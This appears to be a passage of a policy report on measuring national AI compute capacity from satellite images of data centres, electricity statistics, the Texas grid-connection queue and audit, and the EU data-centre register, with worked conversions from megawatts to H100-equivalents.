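Building 3 added 111,000 H100e. If all its chips are Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, it holds about 47,600 of them. Each would account for about 1,660 watts of the building's 79 MW, and about 950 of those watts would go to the chip itself.

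The table divides the site's capacity by building, using the increases in Epoch AI's record.

| Building | Start | IT power (MW) | H100e added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 | 401,000 | 5,080 |

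All five buildings have the same power, but the last would do ten times as much computing as the first, entirely because of the assumed chips. Computing has also grown faster than power at the largest sites. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing has doubled every seven months.

It also means that an owner can greatly increase a site's computing capacity without changing anything visible. If Google replaced the chips in Buildings 1 and 2 with the kind assumed for Building 3, Omaha would go from 199,000 to 333,000 H100e on the same power, and satellite images would show the same towers.

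### Tests against known figures

Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were almost exactly right for the two sites where it obtained the actual cooling capacity. Elsewhere, the model's results were 77% to 118% of values based on other evidence, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips.

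Epoch AI first found larger errors and then adjusted the model to fit the same evidence, so that range probably understates the model's errors at a new site. More generally, Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means a true value between 71 and 140 MW. For computing capacity, the factor is 1.5. If errors in power and errors in chips are independent, these two figures imply a factor of only about 1.25 for the chips. That seems optimistic when one generation of TPUs can do more than twice as much computation per watt as the one before.

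The method works best when several kinds of evidence are available for the same site. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, some from reported power and others from cooling equipment or chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Crusoe, the developer, had published figures for the site's power and number of chips, which very few developers do.

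Misidentifying equipment can make an estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated a power draw of 1.5 GW for one building. It noticed the error because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power. An error that produced a believable number would have been much harder to catch.

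The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations put Colossus 1 between about 200 and 500 MW, compared with a published expected figure of 300 MW. The range includes the published figure, but it is wide enough to include a site two-thirds as large or two-thirds larger. The Federation's author had also worked on Epoch AI's site records, so this is not an independent review. The substations allowed a tighter estimate. Memphis's electricity utility had labelled one of them 150 MW on a public map, and a third substation looked about the same size, so the Federation inferred another 150 MW. The utility's plans for the site matched this estimate.

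These comparisons all concern power or cooling, so they give much less support to the chip counts at sites where the owner has disclosed nothing.

Forecasts based on permits and construction progress are even weaker. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Meta's Prometheus would reach 1 GW of facility power in May 2026. A year later, Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 676 MW, or roughly 810 MW for the whole facility, using its usual ratio of facility power to IT power for large cloud companies.

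### How coverage grew

Epoch AI began publishing its site records in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. These sites held about 2.5 million H100e, which Epoch AI estimated to be about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. The table shows how the collection has changed since then, with blanks where no figure is available for a date.

| Date | Sites | Share of world capacity |
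|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| End of March 2026 | – | 26% |
| 4 August 2026 | 75 | – |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 6 November 2026 | – | 45% |
| 27 November 2026 | 96 | – |
| 30 November 2026 | 99 | – |

The 96 sites of 27 November had 15.1 GW of IT power, and the 99 sites three days later had 15.7 GW.

The share tripled while the world stock was also growing fast. If the stock was between 32 and 37 million H100e at the end of September 2026, as sales trends imply, a 44% share was 14 to 16 million, about six times the capacity of the first 13 sites. Epoch AI has to keep adding sites just to maintain its share. Its share rose by only one percentage point between mid-September and early November, but if the stock grew at its usual rate, the capacity in Epoch AI's records must have risen by almost a fifth.

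By this measure, images and permits have captured far more than the 10–20% that announcements did. But the 45% estimate is rough. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 30% to 78%, so between 22% and 70% of the world's capacity could be unrecorded. Some of that capacity may be chips that nobody has installed yet, which a satellite search for working data centres could not find.

Epoch AI also limits its search mostly to sites that opened in 2024 or later, so its count leaves out most older data centres whose owners have since filled them with AI chips. It accepts smaller sites in other countries to offset its focus on the United States.

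### Huawei's site at Horinger

Satellite images are most useful where owners disclose little. In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) concluded that a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known site.

The images show a campus in three zones. The West and South zones have dense cooling equipment of the kind that AI chips need. The North zone doesn't, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimate. Huawei's documents mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which supports the view that much of the campus is for AI.

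Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the signs that each building had started operating. In June 2025, some of the cooling-tower fans on Building 1 had coloured smears around them. A satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade appears in a slightly different place in each. In March 2026, there was water vapour above some of the same towers. Building 4 had its towers by then but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. Building 5 started in August. The three buildings had 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

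Epoch AI inferred the number of chips from Huawei's sales and the usual delay before installation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the study, gives the estimate as about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Four buildings with dense cooling, including one that had not yet opened, could support 286 MW. Epoch AI compared this figure with the capacity of the substation, 304 MW, and of the backup generators, 230 MW. Neither capacity measures the computers directly, but a serious error in the cooling estimate would probably have put it well outside that range.

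Epoch AI also had to guess how full the buildings were. It multiplied their capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the wider development zone around the campus. 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects the site to reach when the fourth building opens, around the end of December 2026. But Huawei may fill its racks faster or slower than its neighbours. The three working buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if every rack were full.

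Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1.11 million H100e in late November. By those figures, Horinger had 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity. Each megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about 2.5 times as much computing because Nvidia's newest chips are more efficient than Huawei's. The estimate of Horinger's capacity therefore depends heavily on the assumption that Huawei filled the site with its own chips, which is safe at a Huawei site but less so at many others in China.

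Epoch AI's later figure of 1.475 million H100e for Colossus 2 lowers the percentage to 5.5%. The estimate for Horinger had also fallen by almost a third since September. Neither revision changes the main finding that a flagship Chinese site is less than a tenth the size of the largest American one.

The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100e at Horinger in early 2028, when a sixth building should open with Huawei's next generation of chips. Xataka reports about 151,000 for a sister campus in Wuhu in December 2027. According to an unconfirmed report, Horinger could eventually grow to 50 buildings. Satellite images would show construction on that scale long before any chips arrived.

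### What a satellite cannot see

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type and their power use from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their argument, agrees that images can't show what is indoors and claims only that they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Omaha and Horinger support both points, since the buildings and their dates are fairly certain but the chips are largely assumed.

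In China, the assumption about which chips a site uses can change its estimated computing capacity more than twofold. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a larger site in Ulanqab, not far from Horinger. It gives the site 221 MW and 123,000 H100e, assuming the chips are Huawei's 910C, and lists ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the site would have about 260,000 H100e.

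Some Chinese sites probably use Nvidia hardware. *Reuters* (2026) found more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents linking Chinese data centres to Nvidia chips subject to US export restrictions. The projects were worth over $3.2 billion, including buildings and power equipment, and some existed only as plans. One site in Gansu province was due to receive thousands of Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, but *Reuters* couldn't establish whether they had arrived. Documents like these can correct estimates in cases where more satellite images wouldn't help.

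Half-empty halls are a related difficulty. Spinning fans show that a building is working but not how full it is, because a hall with only a third of its racks installed also needs cooling. At Omaha, more than half of the estimated capacity is in Building 3, and the latest sharp image dates from shortly before that building was finished. Thermal imaging might give a better answer. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to tell whether a site is running, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests trying HotSat-2, a thermal satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. But a hot roof would indicate only how much electricity the building was using that day, and its full capacity might be much greater.

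In a shared building, the cooling equipment serves every tenant. Epoch AI's record for an xAI cluster in Atlanta, which Globaia reproduces, lists 11,000 H100s and about 1,450 A100s. These figures come from documents filed with a local development agency, not from an estimate based on cooling. Analysts can still use the whole building's cooling to estimate a national total if the other tenants also run AI chips, but the total will be too high if those tenants run ordinary web servers.

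Satellite images don't show how neighbouring halls are networked, so analysts can't tell from them whether two halls form one cluster above 10^20 OP/s or two clusters below it. This hardly matters for measuring a compute stock, which includes both halls either way.

Some large sites lack the features that usually identify them in satellite images. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Power equipment may also be missing from the images. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a similar satellite-based model, counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 but could see no substation or turbines on the site.

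Small data centres are harder to recognise because they often occupy ordinary commercial buildings. Epoch AI says the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Some could exceed the order's threshold, because sites with recent chips pass it at well under 50 MW.

The reliance on news and leaks may be the hardest problem to fix. Satellites photograph the whole country, but analysts mostly look at places they learned about from an article, a permit or a database. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres without such leads, because the buildings are too generic, and it regards automated searching as mostly a concept so far. Analysts can use imagery to measure the power of a known site fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence that a country has no others.

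## Estimates from electricity use

AI chips need electricity whether or not their owners have announced them, so power data could reveal sites that satellite analysts had no reason to look for. Analysts can multiply the number of servers that manufacturers ship by the power each one draws, or they can start from meter readings and utility bills and infer the hardware from those. Only the second method could provide a check on chip counts, because the first starts from such a count. Nearly all published national figures use the first method.

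### From servers to terawatt-hours

The most detailed US estimate comes from the Energy Department's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is an average draw of 21.9 GW.

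They start from shipment figures supplied by market researchers, mainly IDC. To get the number of servers in use, they add each year's shipments to the previous stock and subtract the servers that have reached the end of their assumed life, which is five years for a server with AI chips. A server's average power is

average power = operating power × u + idle power × (1 − u)

where u is its utilisation, the average workload over the year as a share of the maximum. Multiplying by the number of servers and the 8,760 hours in a year, then adding storage and network equipment, gives the energy used by the computing equipment. The last factor is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment. It averaged 1.145 at US sites with AI equipment in 2024 and 1.45 across all data centres.

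Smith and colleagues separate AI from other computing by hardware. They define AI servers as those with GPUs or custom chips such as TPUs, plus a smaller class of high-memory servers that run AI models on ordinary processors. By 2024, 4.2 million of the 30.9 million servers in US data centres had AI chips. In the main scenario for 2030, AI servers use 55% of a total of 649 TWh, not counting the electricity used to cool them.

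The weakest input is utilisation. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for servers that train models and 20% by 2030 for servers that run them. They relied on advice from industry experts and had hardly any measurements. Their previous edition used 40% for running models. Idle servers draw 20% of their rated power. If a busy server draws its full rating, a training server averages 84% of it over the year and a server at 20% utilisation averages 36%, so the same server uses 2.3 times as much electricity for training as for running models. In one scenario, they raised both idle power and utilisation to 30% for servers that run models, which increased projected US consumption in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh with the same number of chips.

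Converting Berkeley Lab's total back into chips would mostly recover IDC's shipment count, with several more assumptions added. IDC derives that count partly from revenue, as the estimates from chip sales do, and it is uncertain. IDC counts just over seven million AI chips shipped in 2024, including about five million GPUs, most of them H100s or H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed. The sales estimates imply that only about six million H100e were sold worldwide between 2022 and March 2025, including Google's and Amazon's own chips. Both can be right only if many of the GPUs IDC counted were much slower models.

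Estimating a national stock also requires knowing where the chips are, but IDC gives only a worldwide count of custom chips. Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the United States because they found no data on how many are abroad. Google, for example, rents out TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

Revisions to the estimates give some idea of their error. Berkeley Lab previously estimated consumption in 2023 at 176 TWh, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). The new edition of the lab's report estimates that consumption grew 14% to 192 TWh in 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023. Smith and colleagues attribute the revision mainly to lower reported GPU shipments and new assumptions about how much power servers use to run models.

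### The International Energy Agency's series

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy demand from AI* put data-centre consumption worldwide at about 415 TWh in 2024. The IEA attributed 45% of this to the United States, 25% to China and 15% to Europe. The US share comes to 187 TWh, within 3% of Berkeley Lab's figure, but both models use server shipments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. For 2030, Berkeley Lab's US figure of 649 TWh is about 50% higher than the IEA's, which is roughly 430 TWh.

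Total data-centre electricity is a poor measure of a country's AI computing. China used a quarter of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024 but has received only about a tenth of the AI computing capacity added since 2022, while the United States used 45% and received 72%. Chinese chips do less computing per watt, and much of the electricity in both countries runs ordinary servers.

The IEA has separated out AI's electricity use in two ways. In 2025 it divided servers into "accelerated" ones, with GPUs or similar chips, and conventional ones. Its later update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives growth rates for whole AI-focused data centres. The server method counts AI chips in ordinary buildings but leaves out their cooling. Classifying whole sites includes cooling, but it also includes any conventional servers in the same halls and misses AI chips elsewhere.

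According to the update, all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and AI-focused sites used 50% more. The IEA expects a total of 950 TWh in 2030. IEA analyst Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, showed consumption at AI sites tripling between 2025 and 2030 and consumption at conventional sites growing by 40%. Only one split of the 2025 total fits those numbers. If x is the consumption of AI sites in 2025, then

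3x + 1.4 × (485 − x) = 950

and x is about 170 TWh, a little over a third of the total. Because the IEA rounded the growth rates, anything from 140 to 200 TWh is possible.

The 50% growth in electricity use is far below the growth in computing capacity, which has averaged 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More efficient chips explain part of the difference. An analyst who tracked the AI compute stock through electricity use would have missed most of its growth.

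### What the US government collects

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, has acknowledged that no source comprehensively measures data centres' energy use. The EIA used a model to estimate that servers used about 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025.

On 25 March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched three voluntary pilot surveys, covering Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia together with Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies with data centres in those places and planned to ask each company about at least one of its data centres. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for a mandatory survey, the EIA described questions on annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, the type of data centre, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and the servers (EIA,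 2026). Each company would answer only some of the questions. The EIA planned to finish a second round of pilots, in at least three more states, by 30 September and then run a mandatory national survey.

The pilots were designed to test questions. They covered one site per company and asked different sites different questions, so they could not produce a total even for Texas. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, late November 2026) found no published results.

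On 27 November, EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, with about 1,400 respondents. It would run annually from 2027 and ask about the previous year. The public has until 26 January 2027 to comment. EIA's notice does not list the questions and, despite the promise in April, leaves open whether companies must answer.

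With a 1 MW threshold, EIA's form would cover far smaller facilities than the 2023 order. With recent Nvidia chips, 1 MW of IT power supports about 1,200 H100e, less than a fortieth of the order's threshold. EIA estimates that each response would take 8.7 hours, compared with an average of at least 333 hours a year under BIS's much broader rule. EIA would keep individual answers confidential but publish national totals, which BIS never promised to do. The form's usefulness for measuring AI capacity depends heavily on whether the final version keeps the pilots' questions about servers, because analysts with only a total in megawatt-hours would have to guess about the chips.

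Utilities may soon have to report as well. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on foreign coverage, describes a bill that Congress passed on 1 December requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its electricity industry survey. It also describes a new register of customers using 50 MW or more in the area of PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and a dozen other states. Data from utilities would be a real downward source, because utilities read the meters and have no reason to hide a customer.

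For now, even estimates for individual sites rely on assumed consumption. A Harvard-led team took 675 candidate sites from a commercial database, confirmed 403 large cloud data centres with satellite images and building maps, and multiplied each one's capacity by the hours in a year and an assumed rate of use. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* reports a total of 82 TWh and an average site capacity of 39.9 MW. At full capacity all year, those sites would have used 141 TWh, so the team's assumed rate of use averaged about 58%. According to WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026), the estimate covers May 2024 to April 2025. It includes all computing at these sites, not only AI.

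### Converting megawatts into H100e

Dividing a site's power by the power that each H100e needs gives its computing capacity:

H100e = power ÷ power per H100e

Converting electricity use into compute requires a figure for power per H100-equivalent (H100e), which covers servers and network as well as chips and falls with each generation. Colossus 1 used about 1.5 kW per H100 in 2025, or 300 MW for 200,000 chips. At that rate, the order's threshold of 50,500 H100e corresponds to 76 MW. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power and 1.112 million H100e, or 0.85 kW per H100e, at which the same threshold corresponds to 43 MW.

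The same division works for other sites in Epoch AI's records.

| Chips | Site | IT power per H100e (kW) | IT power at the threshold (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | Horinger | 2.1 | 106 |
| Nvidia H100 | Hillsboro | 1.45 | 73 |
| Mostly recent Nvidia chips | Colossus 2 | 0.85 | 43 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | CoreWeave, Norway | 0.83 | 42 |
| Google TPUs of 2026 | Omaha, Building 3 | 0.71 | 36 |
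| Nvidia Rubin | Narvik (planned) | under 0.36 | under 18 |

Nvidia's Rubin chips need about a sixth as much power as Huawei's chips for the same computing. A gigawatt of IT power could therefore supply fewer than 500,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) or almost three million, depending on the chips. At sites such as Omaha and Horinger, the ratio of power to computing only reflects Epoch AI's assumptions about the chips, so it isn't an independent measurement.

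Electricity use will overstate the computing capacity of a country that keeps older chips such as A100s running. An A100 needs about 1 kW once installed but counts as only 0.32 H100e, so it needs about 3.2 kW per H100e. No single conversion rate suits a national stock, and the right average changes every quarter as owners install new chips and retire old ones.

The comparison between the two Colossus sites also mixes two kinds of power. The 300 MW for Colossus 1 matches the capacity of its electricity substations, so it probably includes cooling and other overhead, while the 946 MW for Colossus 2 covers only the computing equipment (IT power). Epoch AI puts facility power 20–50% above IT power. Across its 96 sites in late November 2026, facility power was 19.6 GW and IT power was 15.1 GW, a ratio of 1.3. Applying that ratio to Colossus 2 gives 1.1 kW of facility power per H100e and a threshold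 of about 56 MW. The improvement over Colossus 1 is then about a quarter instead of more than 40%.

Berkeley Lab puts the PUE of AI sites at 1.145, while Epoch AI uses 1.3. The lab's figure is based on energy use over a whole year, but a site needs enough power capacity for its hottest day. Estimates from annual consumption therefore call for a PUE near 1.145, and estimates from a site's power supply in megawatts call for one near 1.3.

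### From a year's electricity to a stock

Starting from annual electricity adds one more step, because computers rarely use all the power available to them. For a consumption of E terawatt-hours,

H100e = E × 10⁹ ÷ (8,760 × PUE × a × k)

where a is average use as a share of capacity and k is the IT power per H100e in kilowatts. Epoch AI puts average use at 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

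The same method can be applied worldwide using the IEA's figures. If AI-focused sites used 170 TWh in 2025, as derived above, with a PUE of 1.145 and average use of 70%, they had about 24 GW of IT capacity. That would be 16 million H100e at 1.5 kW each, or 28 million at 0.85 kW. Changing average use to 60% or 80% moves the lower estimate to 19 million or 14 million.

Chip sales imply a much smaller stock. Chipmakers had sold about 15 million H100e by January 2026, so at the usual growth rate the stock in mid-2025 was only about eight million. For both estimates to be right, the average H100e would have had to use nearly 3 kW, which is plausible for A100s but not for a stock mostly bought in the previous two years. More likely, the sites the IEA counts as AI-focused also run many conventional servers, or the 170 TWh figure is too high. The sales estimates could also be too low, but are unlikely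 to be too low by half.

Average use may also be lower than 60%. Smith and colleagues expect about a fifth of AI server power in 2030 to go to training and the rest to running models. Under their assumptions about utilisation and idle power, the average AI server would draw at most about 46% of its rating. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because a site's capacity can be smaller than the combined ratings of its servers. But replacing 70% with 46% in the calculation raises the estimate from 16 million H100e to more than 24 million, which makes the conflict with chip sales worse. EIA could greatly reduce this uncertainty by collecting meter readings from a few dozen AI sites with known hardware.

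On-site generation can instead make a count from utility meters too low. Developers who can't get a grid connection quickly are planning their own gas plants. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects at US data centres, and satellite tracking by the IEA shows that work has started on about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. For comparison, the 96 sites in Epoch AI's November records have 19.6 GW of facility power in total. Electricity from on-site plants may never pass through a utility's meter, so a national total based on electricity sales could miss some of the newest and largest AI sites.

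Adding up the capacity of on-site generators overstates how much power a data centre needs. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply from on-site gas takes 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, so a 1 GW gas plant implies a need of roughly 590–770 MW. A survey of data centres is more likely than a survey of utilities to find on-site generation, and the EIA asked about it in its pilot surveys.

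### The Texas queue

Developers of large sites must request a connection before using the grid, which creates a record years before the site has any chips. The longest list of such requests is in Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, had about 474 GW of requests from large electricity users in June 2026, around 90% of it for data centres, according to slides by ERCOT (2026). ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that the Texas grid's record demand is 85.5 GW.

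The queue is not a plausible forecast of computing capacity. Its data-centre requests total about 427 GW. If developers filled that with hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, Texas would have some 386 million H100e, more than ten times the world's stock in September 2026. The queue is also growing too fast to track construction. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that it rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, and ERCOT (2026) put it at 410 GW in late March.

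Very little of the load in ERCOT's interconnection queue is running. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's slides, reports that 9.0 GW was approved to draw power in March 2026 and that 3.9 GW, less than 1% of the queue at the time, was observed in operation. The 3.9 GW figure is the useful one for measuring a stock, but it covers all large users, not just AI sites.

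A grid connection request costs little compared with a data centre, so a developer can apply at several places while intending to build at only one. The IEA notes that developers who do build often request more capacity than they need at first. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use only about half of their grid connections on average, because of backup requirements and maintenance. Even a queue with no speculative projects would therefore overstate consumption by about a factor of two.

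ERCOT has begun to filter the list. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT provisionally admitted 362 projects with 191.8 GW to "Batch Zero", its first joint study of large projects, and excluded 373 with more than 300 GW. Applicants must show they are ready to build, for example with permits and a lease or deed. ERCOT can remove projects that don't submit the required documents, which for new sites include a computer model of how the load will behave on the grid. The filter removed more than half of the requested power, but what remains is still over twice the state's record demand.

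Abbott's August letter added a second set of disclosures. He ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit data centres in the connection process before approving any more, and wrote that projects in breach of the rules "must be denied connection to the Texas grid", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). ERCOT sent a survey to 247 projects requesting at least 75 MW and 214 requesting 25 to 75 MW. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) lists the survey's subjects, including the facility, its owners, financial assistance, its own power supply, water and cooling. The survey has more than 250 questions, but chips are not among its headings.

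These projects are about the size of the sites that the 2023 order was meant to find. A 75 MW project with Colossus 1's hardware would have been almost exactly at the order's threshold, and a 25 MW project with Rubin chips could exceed it. The survey could therefore give Texas officials the owner, location and power of nearly every planned site in ERCOT's area that might hold a reportable cluster. They would then only need to ask about the hardware to estimate each site's computing capacity.

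Companies responded to the audit because their grid connections were at stake. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that less than a third of companies replied when Texas surveyed data centres about water earlier in 2026. By 3 December, 95% of the projects in the audit had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). EIA's voluntary pilots offered no such incentive.

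Researchers outside government will see little of the data. ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential and publish only totals, then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to release their energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By 3 December, the developers of six projects had said they were open to this. ERCOT has since offered to publish only each project's county instead of its coordinates. It plans a January 2027 release of the answers from developers who agree.

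## Other compulsory reports: the EU, the UK, China and US export licences

Like Texas, the European Union requires data centres to report their power supply but not their chips. Its register has run since 2024, and Britain is planning one too. US export rules cover chips, but only those that leave the country or change hands abroad. The table converts each scheme's reporting threshold into H100e. For thresholds in watts, it assumes a site full of Nvidia Blackwell chips, at 0.83 kW of IT power per H100e.

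| Scheme | Size limit | Limit in H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU register | 500 kW of IT power | 600 | in force |
| UK bill, most data centres | 1 MW of IT load | 1,200 | not in effect |
| UK bill, a company's own data centre | 10 MW of IT load | 12,000 | not in effect |
| US export framework of January 2025 | 253 million TPP (explained below) | 16,000 | withdrawn |
| US order of October 2023 | 10^20 OP/s | 50,500 at 8 bits | revoked |

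### The EU register

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires them to report installed IT power, floor area, water use, reused heat, renewable energy, and server and storage capacity. They must also report the electricity used by the whole site and by the computing equipment separately. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each 15 May, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre industry's association, EUDCA.

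In the first round, 770 sites had reported by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline. That is 35% of the estimated 2,199 data centres in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY and two research institutes prepared. The table shows the countries with more than 100 estimated sites.

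| Country | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six countries contributed no usable reports. Estonia was one of them, because it sent ranges instead of exact figures for its three sites.

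The 35% is a share of all 2,199 sites, including those too small to have to report. Nobody knows how many are that small, so the compliance rate is unknown. Of the 770 sites that reported, 608 were above the 500 kW threshold. If half of all EU data centres are above it, about 55% of those required to report did so. The estimate of 2,199 is also weak, since it relies partly on Data Center Map, a website where operators list their sites voluntarily. The study had to use such a source because no national government could supply a full count of its own data centres.

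Poor administration explains some of the missing reports. Operators could not file without a reference number from their national government, and many governments were not ready to issue one. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, reported that the Commission and most member states were not enforcing the 2024 deadlines. The exceptions were Germany and the Netherlands, which already had national laws with earlier deadlines. Germany had by far the best response of the large countries, but the Netherlands did worse than France, so enforcement can't be the whole explanation. In Texas, where projects could lose their grid connection if they didn't answer, 95% responded within months.

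These results are only a rough guide to how well BIS's own reporting would have worked, because BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its reporting thresholds and could have phoned them all in a day.

### What the EU reports add up to

The roughly 750 sites that gave a valid figure used an average of 19.8 GWh of electricity in the year, or about 15 TWh in total. The European Commission's *Data centres energy hungry challenge* (2025) puts EU data centres' consumption in 2024 at 70 TWh, so the reports covered about a fifth of it, or slightly more if consumption was lower in 2023. The missing sites therefore seem to be larger on average than those that reported.

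Installed power is harder to add up. The average is 17.1 MW per site, and about 700 sites reported their size, which implies a total of 12 GW. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) gives the same figure for the capacity of all EU data centres in 2025. The match must be a coincidence, because the sites that reported used only a fifth of the electricity consumed by EU data centres.

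The reported electricity use suggests that the 12 GW figure is wrong. Computing equipment at the average site used 15.5 GWh in the year. Running at 17.1 MW, it would have used that much in 905 hours, or 10% of the year. Median IT power was 1.29 MW and median IT consumption was 5.4 GWh, which implies about 4,200 hours at full power, or 48% of the year. If the reporting sites as a group ran at that rate, they had about 2.7 GW of IT power.

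A few unit errors could account for the difference. If an operator enters the power of a 1.29 MW site in watts where the form asks for kilowatts, the register will show 1.29 GW. Seven such errors would add 9 GW. The European Commission study reports suspected unit errors. It also reports implausible full-power hours for nearly a third of sites, with many values below 50 hours or above the 8,760 in a year.

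A corrected total of 2.7 GW is plausible. DCNN's *EUDCA publishes its new 2026 report* (2026) cites industry figures of 10.5 GW for IT power in Europe, including non-EU countries, in 2023. At 2.7 GW, the register would have covered at least a quarter of the EU's capacity, roughly in line with its share of the electricity.

The same kind of error could have affected BIS's data. If one respondent had stated a cluster's speed in teraFLOPS where the form asked for petaFLOPS, the figure for that cluster would have exceeded all the others combined. With only 15 respondents, an official would probably have noticed. The EU has hundreds of respondents, and its study recommends a check that warns operators as they type. Borderstep Institute's *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance and sustainability* (2025) calls for such checks and at least one more round of data.

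### Why the register can't count AI chips

Even a complete and accurate EU register would not show how much AI compute the EU has, because operators don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones in the electricity data. If all 2.7 GW had powered H100s, the reporting sites would have held about 1.9 million H100e. The list of announced clusters had only 50,000 H100e for the EU in March 2025. The true figure must lie between these two, and the electricity data doesn't narrow the range.

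The question about server capacity might have helped, but the regulation doesn't define a common unit for the answers. Uptime Institute (2025) points out that ordinary servers and GPU servers need different measures of capacity, and asks that operators at least state which one they used. Equinix, a large data-centre company, advised its tenants to report transactions per second per watt, which measures efficiency rather than capacity. According to the Commission's own study, the indicator may have been too vague and could not capture the performance of GPU servers.

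The answers also cover only part of the hardware. According to EUDCA, operators did not have to report on IT equipment in 2024, and in 2025 they had to report only equipment installed after 6 June 2024. This would leave out H100s installed in 2023, but the limit matters less for AI than for other computing because most of the world's AI chips are newer than the cutoff.

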